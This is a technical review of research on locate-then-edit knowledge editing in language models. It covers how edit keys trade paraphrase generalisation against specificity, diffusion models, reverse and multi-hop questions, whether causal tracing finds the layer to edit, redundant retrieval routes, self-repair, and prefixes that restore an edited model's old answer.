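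If we treat these cosines as shares of the edit, the earlier Slovenia example fails in both ways. "Europe" starts with a lead of 3, and the full edit shifts the gap by 6 toward "Antarctica". A paraphrase about Slovenia receives 0.39 of the edit, a shift of 2.3, so the model still answers "Europe". The prompt about Croatia receives 0.54, a shift of 3.2, so the model answers "Antarctica". As before, a larger value can't fix this. Actual shares depend on whitened similarity, so these numbers are only an illustration.

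A simple model of the key shows what the editor is trading. Suppose the key is the sum of a wording part $t$ and a subject part $s$, and that all the different parts are perpendicular. The edit key is then $t+s$. A paraphrase changes only $t$, and a prompt about another country changes only $s$. With the identity matrix in place of $C$, their shares are

$$\rho_{\text{paraphrase}} = \frac{\|s\|^2}{\|t\|^2+\|s\|^2}, \qquad \rho_{\text{other subject}} = \frac{\|t\|^2}{\|t\|^2+\|s\|^2}$$

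A question about Slovenia's currency also keeps $s$ and changes $t$, so it receives the same share of the edit as the paraphrase. At the last subject token, $t$ is small or absent, so both receive nearly the whole edit, while a prompt about Croatia receives little. At the last relation token, $t$ is large, so the paraphrase and the currency question receive little of the edit, while the prompt about Croatia receives much of it.

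The two shares add up to 1 and the two measured cosines add up to 0.93, which is close, but two averages are weak support for such a simple model. The subject constraint gives a better test. Prompts about other subjects share much of the wording, so protecting them should reduce the weight of $t$. Other subjects should then receive less of the edit, while paraphrases and other questions about the same subject receive more. GPT-2 XL changed in all three ways. GPT-J changed in two of them, but its paraphrase score fell from 82.0% to 74.2% instead of rising.

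An editor could avoid the trade-off if the keys for different wordings of one relation shared a large component that the keys for other relations lacked. The edit could then respond to that component together with the subject. The lists of languages in the later layers suggest that such a component exists, but a cosine of 0.39 suggests that it is only a modest part of the whole key.

RETS changes the layer as well as the token, so comparing it with ROME does not isolate the effect of token position. Liu and colleagues tried RETS at different layers on 50 prompts and found that the damage to other subjects varied and was even worse at some earlier layers. This makes token position the more likely cause of the damage. The subject constraint lowered the fluency of the text that the edited GPT models generated.

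### When attention runs in both directions

If the last subject token matters only because of the causal mask, its advantage should disappear in diffusion models, where every subject token can attend to the full name and the relation.

The relation does enter the subject's vectors in these models. When Guo and colleagues let the subject's tokens in LLaDA-8B attend only to the relation's words in the first attention layer, the layer kept 84% of its effect on recall, compared with 21% when those tokens could attend only to each other. In a separate experiment, they used the vector at an entity's name to identify which of four facts about that entity a question asked for. Removing what the first attention layer had brought in from the relation reduced accuracy to chance, but the entity itself could still be identified 100% of the time.

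They then used their ROME-based editor to make the same edits at the first subject token, at the last subject token, or with the average over all subject tokens. They used 4,694 edits to choose a position, then checked the comparison on 1,000 new edits from BAKE, a benchmark that also tests facts in reverse.

| Position in LLaDA-8B | Edit prompt | Paraphrase | Reverse question |
|---|---|---|---|
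| First subject token | 97.5% | 67.6% | 58.6% |
| Average over the subject | 97.9% | 75.4% | 58.6% |
| Last subject token | 98.2% | 82.1% | 61.0% |

All three positions therefore provide a usable key. But the edit prompt column is limited evidence about the mask, because ROME can impose a target value on almost any key, and the edit prompt reproduces nearly the same key after the edit. An edit at the first token of a name could pass this test in an autoregressive model too. Such an edit might also affect other names that start the same way, which this comparison did not measure. The reverse questions probably provide little evidence about the subject's position either, because the editor installs a separate key for them at the new answer.

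Editing at the last subject token scores 14.5 points higher on paraphrases than editing at the first. Guo and colleagues suggest that later tokens in a name gather more surrounding context, so an edit there responds to a slightly wider range of prompts. They do not test this idea, and it does not explain why later tokens would gather more context when every token can attend to the whole prompt.

Park and Jo make a closer comparison by matching diffusion models with autoregressive models of the same size and depth. Causal tracing found the strongest effects in the early-to-middle MLPs at the last subject token, both in the autoregressive Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B and in their diffusion counterparts, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B. Editing also worked best at that token in all four models. The traced effect was more spread out in the diffusion models, even for facts that both models in a pair predicted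 with similar confidence. In LLaDA, its peak was 18 to 57% of the peak in Llama.

They repeated the test of editing positions with MEMIT in three more diffusion models.

| Diffusion model | First subject token | Last subject token | First token after the subject | First answer mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-1.5-8B | 68% | 95% | 41% | 52% |
| DiffuLLaMA-7B | 65% | 96% | 33% | 0% |
| DiffuGPT-medium | 62% | 91% | 65% | 25% |

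These are success rates on the edit prompts themselves, so the first subject token looks much less usable here than in Guo and colleagues' results. Scoring may explain part of the difference, because Park and Jo required the model to generate the new answer, whereas Guo and colleagues only required it to be more probable than the old one. MEMIT also lacks ROME's hard constraint and edits many facts at once, so edits to names that begin with the same token may interfere with each other if their keys at that token are still similar.

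The causal mask can't be the only reason the last subject token works best, because models without one also show this preference. Some of them may have inherited it, since Dream started from Qwen's weights, DiffuLLaMA from Llama-2's, and DiffuGPT from GPT-2's. But LLaDA was trained from scratch and still shows the preference.

The diffusion results support the narrower claim that the mask keeps later relation words out of the subject's key. They also suggest that removing the mask does not make edits carry over better to paraphrases. With a standard ROME-style edit, Guo and colleagues found that the new answer was more likely than the old one on 53.7% of CounterFact paraphrases in LLaDA and 72.1% in Dream. ROME scored above 90% on this measure in the autoregressive models that Liu and colleagues tested. The lower diffusion scores fit the trade-off, because a key that includes the relation's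 wording can change whenever the wording does.

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the mask, though, because diffusion models have a different training objective, and LLaDA and Llama also learned from different data. The editing methods in these studies were also applied at different layers and built their keys from different sets of prompts. A better test would train two models on the same data with the same objective, one with the causal mask and one without, and then make the same edits at every subject position. It would also need to include names that share a first token and other questions about the edited subject, because the mask should matter most for those prompts.

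## What happens when the prompt never names the subject?

After a ROME edit changes the Eiffel Tower's location to Rome, GPT-2 writes about the tower as a Roman landmark whenever the prompt names it. But GPT-2 still writes about the Colosseum when prompted about the sights of Rome, and still places the tower in Paris when prompted about Paris.

The share formula predicts this. A question about Rome's sights contains no token whose key resembles that of the last token in "Eiffel Tower", so the edited model computes almost the same thing as the original. If the model's continuation mentions the Eiffel Tower, the name becomes part of the text and the edit takes effect from there.

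Edits also fail when the prompt describes the subject without naming it. After a model was edited to give English as the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux, it answered "English" when the prompt used her name but still answered "French" when the prompt identified her only through one of her films.

These examples are hand-picked, and the one about Rome is not a fair test. Rome has many sights, so the Colosseum would be a good answer even if the tower had moved there.

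### Asking for the fact in reverse

Xu, Ma and colleagues avoided this problem in the BAKE benchmark, which they introduced in *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing* (2023). They asked open questions only about relations that have a single right answer in reverse. For example, one edit makes Paris the capital of England, and the reverse question is "What is the capital of England?" They kept an edit only if the original model gave the old answer to the reverse question, in this case London.

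Llama-3-8B, edited with AlphaEdit, recalled 98.45% of the new facts when prompted in the direction of the edit and 0.88% when prompted in reverse. Most of the nine methods that Xu and colleagues tested did not even raise the probability of the right answer in reverse. This suggests that the edits did not activate at all, rather than activating too weakly to displace the model's original answer.

Ordinary fine-tuning can also fail in reverse. A model fine-tuned on "A is B" often can't produce A when asked about B, which researchers call the reversal curse. Because fine-tuning uses no such key, the reverse failures of edited models are consistent with the key being the cause but don't prove it.

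*Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* (2025) goes too far in claiming that all editing algorithms suffer from the reversal curse. Xu and colleagues also tested a method that puts the new fact in the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged, and Llama-3-8B then answered 51.78% of the reverse questions correctly. The model can often reverse a fact stated in the prompt, so an inability to reason backwards can't explain a score of 0.88%.

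Diffusion models are another exception. In the sentence "Paris is the capital of England", an editor can mask "Paris" and optimise a value at "England" that makes the model restore "Paris". Guo and colleagues added keys from such positions to their edits. Success on BAKE's reverse questions rose from 22.4% to 63.2% in LLaDA-8B and from 20.3% to 83.6% in Dream-7B. Published editors for autoregressive models gained less than three points.

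Guo and colleagues argue that the causal mask leaves an autoregressive model with no key on the object's side. This is true within that one sentence, because "England" comes after "Paris" and so can't help predict it. But an editor can compute a second edit from the prompt "The capital of England is", where "England" comes first.

### How a model finds a subject that the prompt only implies

Suppose an edit changes the capital of Spain from Madrid to Hartford. The model now answers "Hartford" when asked for the capital of Spain, but it still answers "Madrid" when asked for the capital of the country where Pablo Picasso held citizenship.

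This example comes from Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing*, who studied how GPT-J answers such two-step questions. Together with the usual three-step account of recall, their measurements suggest this sequence across the model's 28 layers:

1. Early MLPs add information about Picasso to the vector at the end of his name.
2. Information about his country reaches the last token of the prompt. "Spain" is easiest to decode there in layers 15 to 17.
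3. MLPs at that token, in roughly layers 17 to 21, use this hidden representation of Spain to look up its capital.
4. "Madrid" becomes easiest to decode in layers 21 to 24.

PMET, the editor they tested, changes layers 3 to 8 and reads its keys at the last subject token. By the time "Spain" forms at the last token of the Picasso question, those layers have already run. A transformer runs its layers once per token, from bottom to top, so a vector formed in layer 15 can't go back through layer 5. To pass "Spain" through the edited layers, the model would have to write the word and then read it as new text.

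Zhang and colleagues tested whether the hidden "Spain" affects the answer. They changed the vector at the last token to make the intermediate entity very hard to decode, while keeping the answer's decoded probability at that layer the same. Doing this in layers 17 to 19 lowered the answer's final probability. Removing an unrelated word had no clear effect, and neither did removing the subject in single-step questions, except at the input layer.

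Their evidence for the MLP lookup is weaker. They removed the intermediate entity from an MLP's output and then decoded the answer from the same output. This changes the output, not the key that would trigger the lookup. "Spain" and "Madrid" probably have related output vectors, so removing one could make the other harder to decode even if no lookup took place. Removing unrelated words as a control doesn't rule this out.

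Zhang and colleagues provide more direct support by comparing edited models on two kinds of two-step questions, with about 300 of each. One kind names the subject of the edited fact, as in "The mayor of the capital city of Spain is", and the other only implies it, as in "The capital city of the country where Barcelona is located is".

| Edited fact | Format | Unedited model, old answer | After PMET, new answer |
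|---|---|---|---|
| First step, subject named | Question | 50.62% | 64.29% |
| Second step, subject implied | Question | 41.72% | 2.93% |
| First step, subject named | Sentence to complete | 20.31% | 43.37% |
| Second step, subject implied | Sentence to complete | 18.63% | 4.60% |

The unedited model handled the two kinds of question about equally well, so the second kind isn't simply too hard for it. When the prompt names Spain, the edit takes effect and later layers can often use "Hartford" to find the mayor. EVOKE's question about which college the founder of Microsoft attended also names the edited subject, Microsoft.

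### Editing the deeper layers

If the model looks up an implied subject in deeper layers, editing those layers should help. Zhang and colleagues' method, IFMET, first makes a normal PMET edit in layers 3 to 8. It then edits layers 16 to 20 at the last token of the prompt, using two-step prompts that lead to the edited subject. The table shows results for GPT-J on questions from MQuAKE, a benchmark of multi-hop questions about edited facts.

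| Method | Multi-hop questions | Edit prompts | Neighbouring facts kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| PMET | 15.94% | 88.21% | 78.60% |
| IFMET | 28.38% | 99.56% | 69.87% |
| Second edit in shallow layers | 15.07% | 99.56% | 70.31% |
| Second edit with single-step prompts | 17.69% | 100.00% | 77.71% |
| Second edit not at the last token | 18.12% | 88.21% | 78.60% |
| Second edit only | 23.14% | 66.59% | 62.61% |

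Two-step prompts did not help in the shallow layers, and single-step prompts did little in the deep layers. The gain came from combining the right layers, token and prompts, as the account predicts. The same pattern appeared in Llama-2-7B, where accuracy on multi-hop questions rose from 16.38% to 28.38%, but the share of neighbouring facts preserved dropped from 73.41% to 65.50%.

Across all 3,000 questions in this version of the benchmark, IFMET gained most on those where the edits came at the end of the chain. The unedited GPT-J already gave the new answer to 7.0% of those questions. PMET scored 6.5%, so its edits had no visible effect, while IFMET scored 33.4%. But IFMET's two-step edit prompts use the same relations as the benchmark, so some of the gain may come from their resemblance to the test questions.

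Some of the results fit less well. When the edited fact was in the middle of a longer chain, the prompt also only implied the subject, but accuracy was lower with IFMET (15.3%) than with PMET (16.1%).

Asking the model to reason in writing also helped PMET less than expected. If GPT-J writes "Spain" before it answers, the name can trigger the shallow edit. Yet on questions where the edited fact came last in the chain, PMET's accuracy rose only to 11.9%, and the model gave the old answer 43.2% of the time. GPT-J may have skipped the intermediate step, or the worked examples in the prompt may have weakened the edit, but the accuracy scores don't show which. The edited Qwen3.5-9B did much better in the chat tests by Ye and colleagues, but many of those questions may have named the edited subject.

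### Changing attention as well as MLPs

IFMET does not edit attention. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) argue in *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* that an edit also has to change the components that carry a fact from one reasoning step to the next. Their method, MCircKE, runs the model on a multi-hop prompt about one person and a matching prompt about another, such as Fernando Santos and Lionel Messi. It estimates how much each connection contributes to the difference between the two answers. It then keeps the connections that contribute most (10,000 in GPT-2 XL) and trains low-rank additions to the attention and MLP matrices they involve, using only the single-step statement of the new fact.

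| Model | ROME, single facts | ROME, multi-hop | MCircKE, single facts | MCircKE, multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL (2019, 1.5 billion parameters) | 61.5% | 12.5% | 73.9% | 49.0% |
| GPT-J (2021, 6 billion) | 52.5% | 23.2% | 85.2% | 59.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B (2024, 7 billion) | 85.8% | 39.0% | 87.9% | 46.2% |

In GPT-2 XL, the gap between single facts and multi-hop questions was 49 points for ROME and 25 for MCircKE. In Qwen, the gaps were 47 and 42, so changing the routing made much less difference in the newest model tested. Even that model is two years old and small by current standards, so the large improvement in GPT-2 XL is weak evidence about recent large models.

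ROME and MCircKE also compute the update differently, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of attention. An ablation in GPT-2 Large comes closer, because every version uses the same kind of training. Updating only the MLPs gave 26.0% on multi-hop questions, updating the whole model gave 39.3%, and updating only the selected components gave 67.7%. Allowing attention to change seems to help, but selecting the components helped more. MCircKE selects them using a multi-hop prompt built from the facts behind the test question, information the other versions don't use.

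The MLP-only version did poorly even though it could change deep layers as well as shallow ones. This agrees with the IFMET ablation, in which single-step prompts had little effect in the deep layers. Being able to change the right weights is not enough if the model never uses them on the edit prompt the way it does on a multi-hop question.

Zhao and colleagues also looked for attention heads that supply the intermediate entity. In GPT-2 Large, those heads had a median layer of 23, compared with 31 for heads that mainly affect the final answer. But they identified the first group using single-step questions that ask directly for the intermediate entity, so the result doesn't show that the same heads supply it when it is only a step towards another answer. The decoding by Zhang and colleagues is better evidence because they did it while the model was answering the two-step question.

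A missing name can't account for ROME's whole gap, either. Zhang and colleagues placed 1,824 of their 3,000 MQuAKE questions in the group with edits at the start of the chain, where the question usually names an edited subject. PMET answered only 12.1% of that group correctly. Long chains can fail for other reasons, and many of these questions depend on several edits at once.

### A synthetic model with a shared memory

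If the model looked up a fact in the same place whether the subject was named or implied, a single edit could serve both kinds of question. In *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking*, Niu (2026) built small models that can do this. The models learn roughly 40,000 artificial facts about 2,000 entities, then answer two-step questions about them. Some have a separate memory that they read several times while processing a question. Some also run the same layers repeatedly, which Niu calls a loop.

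Niu edited the first fact in a chain and counted how often the answer to the two-step question changed to the one the new fact implies. The count includes only questions the model answered correctly before the edit, and only edits that worked on the single-step question.

| Model | Two-step answers that followed the edit, range over five training runs |
|---|---|
| No loop, no shared memory | 0 to 3% |
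| Loop only | 4 to 30% |
| Shared memory only | 71 to 96% |
| Loop and shared memory | 78 to 92% |

For each fact Niu tested, the model with both features retrieved it from the same part of its memory whether the question was directly about that fact or required it as the second step of a chain. Suppressing that part usually destroyed recall of the fact, while suppressing other parts had almost no effect.

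This shows that a single edit can carry through a chain when both steps read from a shared memory. It doesn't directly test an implied subject, because every question names the subject of the edited fact. Editing the second fact instead would test this, and the shared storage suggests that such an edit should work. The memory isn't strictly necessary, since some edits also carried through in models that had only a loop. Niu edited different kinds of weights in models with and without the memory, so the memory may not account for the whole difference.

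A small synthetic model is useful because the researcher knows every fact it was trained on and can check where the model reads each one. Niu acknowledges that results from such a model don't show that pretrained language models have a comparable memory. They also don't show that pretrained models fail because they lack one.

Results from the synthetic model may not generalise to GPT-J. The synthetic model without a loop or shared memory almost never carried an edit from the first step to the second, even when the question named the subject. GPT-J also lacks both features, but it gave the right new answer to 64% of the questions that named the edited subject. The synthetic model had probably memorised many two-step answers whole, whereas GPT-J seems to work out at least some of them one step at a time.

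## Is a fact recalled only through the edited layers?

ROME and MEMIT leave most of a model's weights unchanged. If those weights can also supply the old answer, an edit has to overcome their contribution, which may vary from prompt to prompt.

Locate-then-edit methods assume that a few MLP layers store most of the model's information about Slovenia's continent. An edit can succeed on its own prompt even if this is false. The search for the target value runs the whole model, so the loss already includes whatever the unedited layers add in favour of "Europe", and the search normally continues until "Antarctica" is more probable than "Europe". But the search does not account for test prompts on which the unedited layers favour "Europe" more strongly.

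### Does causal tracing find the best layer to edit?

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) was the first serious challenge to the storage assumption. The researchers took 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completed correctly and used causal tracing to score every layer for each fact. The score was the fraction of the answer's lost probability that returned when they restored the MLP outputs of five neighbouring layers. They then used ROME to edit each fact at nine layers, one at a time, and measured how much of the possible increase in the new answer's probability each edit achieved.

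Tracing scores barely predicted whether an edit would succeed. If the best place to change a fact is where the model stores it, edits should work best at layers with high tracing scores. But at layer 6, ROME's default in GPT-J, the correlation between tracing score and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing scores raised this to only 94.8%. For many facts, tracing scores peaked well outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT edit, yet the edits still worked.

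These figures partly reflect how easy the task was. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer except the last of the 28, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. The last layer probably accounts for much of the 94.7%. Edits there fail because no attention follows that layer to carry a value written at the subject to the final token, which has nothing to do with where the fact is stored.

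Hase and colleagues also got the same result when they scored paraphrases and neighbouring facts, and when they used zsRE, GPT-2 XL or a different localisation method. They tried other kinds of edit too, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, using ROME, MEMIT and two forms of fine-tuning. Tracing explained at most an additional 3.2% of the variance.

A defender of ROME could reply that causal tracing finds where the model carries information about a fact, which need not be the best place to change it. Hase and colleagues accept this and credit tracing with drawing attention to MLPs at the last subject token. Meng and colleagues also checked their choice of layer by trying edits at many layers. The reply is fair, but accepting it means giving up the idea that an edit works because it rewrites the place where the model stores the fact.

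Tracing may still be a rough guide to the best layer on average, even if it can't pick the layer for a particular fact. Park and Jo compared the average tracing effect with average edit success across groups of layers in diffusion models. The rank correlation was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, where edits still worked in later layers even though the tracing effect had faded there.

The layer traced for a single fact can also depend on the prompt's wording. Benz and colleagues traced the Eiffel Tower's location with three prompts. The peak was at layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", at layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and at layer 20 for a third wording. This is only one fact, but the result suggests that there may be no single layer where a model recalls it.

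To explain why an edit can work so far from the traced layer, Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact and only some happen to, so a change in one layer can override what others contribute. The residual stream makes this plausible. A vector that layer 6 adds at the end of "Slovenia" stays in the running sum, and attention heads in layer 20 can still read it, even if layer 10 has added more evidence for "Europe".

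### Can the same fact take several routes?

*Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) investigates which layers a model needs to recall a given fact. The experiments used 2,000 CounterFact prompts for each model, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, and intervened only at the tokens of the subject's name.

Their first intervention, the "lock", copies the subject's vectors from the output of one layer into all later layers, so the subject gets no further processing. For "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they looked for the earliest layer where they could apply the lock and the model would still answer "German".

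The second intervention, "isolate", tests which layers before that point are necessary. It passes Merkel's vectors through only a chosen set of layers and gives every other layer the vectors from a matching prompt about Bill Gates, for whom the answer is "English". If the model still answers "German", processing Merkel's name didn't require the skipped layers. The search starts at the input and, at each step, skips as many layers as possible without changing the answer.

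They then repeated the search without requiring the path to end at the earliest possible layer, which often produced a second path.

| Average over 2,000 prompts | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer of the first path (counting from 0) | 4.6 | 8.0 |
| Steps in the first path, including the input embedding | 5.9 | 8.0 |
| First paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Prompts with a different second path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
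| Steps in the second path | 9.5 | 10.5 |
| Last layer of the second path | 13.9 | 18.1 |

Both models provide strong evidence that recall takes several layers. "Non-contiguous" describes Qwen better than Llama, where two thirds of the first paths used every layer up to their end. The evidence for redundancy should be read more cautiously, because a second path counts as different even if it shares most of its layers with the first. Hochman and colleagues also acknowledge that the model may never use these deeper paths in a normal run. But their search tried only two end points, so it may have missed other paths.

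Editors usually change layers 4 to 8 in Llama-3-8B, a closely related model. If the results for the early end of the first path carry over, the subject's vector is often already enough to produce the old answer when it reaches those layers. In those cases, the edit can't prevent recall of the old fact and has to add something that outweighs it.

The lock freezes only the subject's tokens, and later tokens still pass through every layer. "German" therefore need not already be present in Merkel's vector at layer 5, because an MLP at the end of the prompt could use an early vector that identifies Merkel to look up her language. That lookup would use a different key, and an edit at her name might not affect it.

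Other tokens seem to take information from the subject at several depths. When Hochman and colleagues supplied the finished subject vector only to the layers above the end of the first path, and the Gates vectors to the layers below, Llama gave the wrong answer in 44.5% of cases and Qwen in 56.1%. In about 15% of all paths, the correct subject information had to reach later tokens as early as layer 0. An edit in layer 5 cannot change what attention has already copied from the name.

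Hochman and colleagues suggest that their findings explain the result of Hase and colleagues. If recall requires several transformations of the subject's vector, an edit can succeed by changing any one of them, wherever the knowledge is stored. They made no edits to test this explanation, and it does not fit well with ROME's success in late layers of GPT-J, far beyond the layers where the first paths ended in Llama and Qwen.

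Another of their experiments suggests a simpler explanation. Replacing the subject's vectors with those of Gates after the first path had ended changed the answer in more than 99% of cases. The model therefore still reads the subject's vectors after they need no more processing, and an edit at any layer before those reads can interfere with them.

### How separate contributions add up to an answer

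Because the residual stream is a sum, researchers can split a candidate word's score into the contribution of each attention head and MLP, apart from a normalisation step. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, did this for 106 handwritten prompts in Pythia-2.8b, a model with 2.8 billion parameters, and found four kinds of contribution at the final token:

- Subject heads read the subject and extract facts about it, often whatever the question is. One of them still promotes "basketball" when the prompt asks which country Michael Jordan is from.
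- Relation heads read the words of the relation and promote many possible answers, such as a range of countries. They hardly depend on the subject.
- Mixed heads read both.
- MLPs at the final token also promote answers of the right type without favouring the correct one.

These supplied 18%, 24%, 27% and 30% of the correct answer's score respectively, excluding several components that lowered it. None was usually enough alone, but the correct answer was the one whose score all four raised.

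The made-up example below shows what this means for an edit. Each number is a component's contribution to the logit of "Europe" minus its contribution to the logit of "Antarctica", so a negative number favours "Antarctica". The edit changes only what the subject heads read, and the example leaves out mixed heads. The second prompt is "Slovenia, like Austria and Italy, belongs to the continent of".

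| Component | Edit prompt, before | Edit prompt, after | Second prompt, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads reading "Slovenia" | +2 | −4 | −4 |
| Relation heads | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| MLPs at the final token | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Heads reading "Austria" and "Italy" | 0 | 0 | +4 |
| Total | +3 | −3 | +1 |

If an edit only reduced the subject heads' term from +2 to 0, "Europe" would still win by 1. To change the answer to "Antarctica", the edit has to push that term below −1 to outweigh the other components' +1 for "Europe". In this example, it does so easily on the edit prompt.

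The second prompt has the same key at "Slovenia", so it receives the full edit there. The edit still fails, because the names of two other European countries provide new evidence for "Europe". Neither a better key nor a more exact reproduction of the target value would help. The edit could also fail without those names if a different wording of the relation made the relation heads or MLPs promote "Europe" more strongly.

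The contributions that favor all continents equally don't affect whether "Europe" or "Antarctica" ranks higher, but they help both rank above words that aren't continents. If a paraphrase makes it less clear that the answer should be a continent, a third answer may rank first. This could explain some of the difference between the lenient and strict paraphrase scores.

Heads in real models don't separate into types as cleanly as in the example. Chughtai and colleagues defined the boundaries between the three types somewhat arbitrarily, though they found all three in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J as well. In the larger Pythia-6.9b, some heads that attended only to the relation also favoured the correct answer, because attention had already copied information about the subject to the relation's tokens. When the researchers blocked that copying in prompts about athletes, one such head stopped favouring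 the right sport. An edit can affect heads like this only if the copying happens above the edited layer.

### What self-repair adds

The numbers in the example stay fixed when one component changes, but in a real model, later components may respond to the change. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied 1,209 CounterFact prompts in a seven-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla model. At the final token, they replaced one attention layer's output with that layer's output from an unrelated prompt, then measured how the contributions of later layers changed.

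Another attention layer often contributed more to the original answer's score. Some late MLPs, which normally lower the score of the leading word, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost score. At that rate, removing a component that would otherwise lower the score of "Europe" by 2 logits would lower it by only 0.6.

This self-repair is much less regular for individual attention heads. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) tested several model families on ordinary text and found that the amount of repair varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes later components restored more than the head had contributed. In their example of partial repair, a head adds 0.5 to the correct word's score, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2.

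Part of the repair comes from normalisation. Before computing the scores, the model divides the final vector by a number $S$ proportional to its length. Removing a useful head usually shortens the vector, so the new divisor $S'$ is smaller and everything left counts for more. For a head in the last layer with no later components to respond, the change in the correct word's score is

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'}-1\Big)\,\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta DE$$

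where $\Delta DE$ is the change in the head's own contribution. If the original score is 15, the head contributed 0.5 and $S/S'$ is 1.02, the score falls by only 0.21. A 2% change in length has made up for more than half of the loss.

Rushing and Nanda estimate the effect of normalisation at around 30%, but they describe this as a share of the head's contribution in one place and of the repair in another. They suggest that some self-repair may be a by-product of forcing the model into a state it would never normally reach. Normalisation multiplies the scores of "Europe" and "Antarctica" by the same factor, so only the responses of later heads and MLPs could restore an old answer that has lost its lead.

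The claim that models repair themselves after an edit is therefore too simple. ROME adds a new value at the subject, whereas these experiments removed contributions at the final token. ROME also runs all the later layers when it searches for that value, so the value already accounts for their response on the edit prompt. Self-repair could interfere with the edit on other prompts if later layers respond differently there, but neither study tested edited models. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) examines ROME and MEMIT edits and argues that they use excessive attention to suppress the redundant routes without erasing them.

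Self-repair is a more immediate problem for experiments that look for facts by removing components. A small drop in the answer's score may mean that the component does little, or that other components have compensated for its removal. Chughtai and colleagues avoided this by removing only each component's direct contribution to the scores, so later components couldn't respond. The table shows how much this increased the loss on the correct answer for three of their relations.

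| Relation | Subject heads | Relation heads | Mixed heads | MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plays the sport of | 17% | 254% | 346% | 483% |
| Is in the country of | 250% | 710% | 375% | 207% |
| Has the primary macronutrient of | 191% | 11% | 69% | 189% |

The balance differs greatly between relations, although each row covers at most 15 prompts. The rest of the model may therefore counteract an edit at the subject much more strongly for some kinds of fact than for others.

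### Do Qwen models rely more on attention?

Researchers developed ROME and MEMIT on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, where causal tracing implicated MLPs in factual recall. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated the tracing on 17 models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, using 100 facts that each model could recall. In most GPT and Llama models, early MLPs had the largest effects at the last subject token. In Qwen2.5 and the DeepSeek models built on it, early attention layers also had large effects, which were more prominent than those of the MLPs in the smaller models.

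A second test gave a conflicting result. Choe and colleagues restored the subject's vector but left one module's output corrupted, then measured how much of the recovery disappeared. They did this at the layers where each module's effect was most concentrated.

| Model | Recovery lost without attention | Recovery lost without MLP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31.3% | 69.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10.8% | 89.4% |
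| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8.3% | 83.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −0.1% | 83.6% |

By this test, the two Qwen-based models depend on MLPs about as much as Llama does. Choe and colleagues argue that the test understates the role of attention, because information can bypass a blocked attention layer. They therefore adapted Geva and colleagues' test as a third check, zeroing five consecutive layers at the last subject token and counting the related words left in its vector. Blocking early attention greatly reduced this count in the Qwen models, which supports their view.

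That drop doesn't show that attention stores the facts, because early attention also combines the parts of a name, and a model can't recall much about a person or place it hasn't identified. The tracing pattern persisted when Choe and colleagues used only single-token subjects, whose names have no parts to combine. This counts against the explanation, but they report only the first test for those subjects.

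The results don't divide neatly by model family either. Llama-3.2-3B also depended on early attention in the third test, and the 7B DeepSeek model based on Qwen gave inconsistent results. Model size, the number of attention heads, the type of attention and the vocabulary size didn't explain the differences. *Moir* (2026) reported strong tracing effects in the MLPs of Qwen3-8B, concentrated in layers 8 to 17. It traced only MLPs, so it can't show whether attention matters more, but it suggests that MLPs remain important in a newer Qwen model.

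Choe and colleagues recommend that editing methods for Qwen target attention more than MLPs. They didn't test this with edits, and existing results give little sign that MLP edits work worse in Qwen than in other models. Yan and colleagues found that ROME did about as well with reworded subjects in Qwen2-7B as in Llama-2-7B. Dai and colleagues found that MEMIT, when making 10,000 edits at once, did far better in Qwen2.5-7B than in Llama-2-7B. An MLP edit might override a fact that attention supplies, so these results don't show where Qwen stores its facts, but they make it doubtful that a reliance on early attention is a major reason edits fail in Qwen.

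## How do later attention heads decide between the old and the new answer?

An edited model can give the new answer to a prompt but return to the old one when a few words are added before the prompt. In one example, an edit makes Llama-3-8B-Instruct complete "The President of the United States is" with Donald Trump instead of Joe Biden. If the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" comes first, the model answers "Joe Biden" again. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (Xie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) calls this superficial editing.

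These cases keep the subject's name and the wording of the prompt the same, so they are useful for studying the last step of recall, in which attention heads bring an answer to the final token.

### Prompts that bring the old answer back

Xie and colleagues built three kinds of prefix from the old answer: up to three sentences of its Wikipedia summary, its name repeated several times, and a yes-or-no question that states the old fact. The table shows how often the edited model generated the old answer when each kind of prefix came before a CounterFact prompt.

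| Model | Method | Wikipedia summary | Repeated name | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | ROME | 55.0% | 61.7% | 38.4% |
| | MEMIT | 52.8% | 40.2% | 37.2% |
| | AlphaEdit | 72.5% | 68.2% | 34.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ROME | 56.0% | 52.6% | 64.2% |
| | MEMIT | 34.5% | 30.7% | 37.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | ROME | 59.5% | 48.7% | 68.5% |
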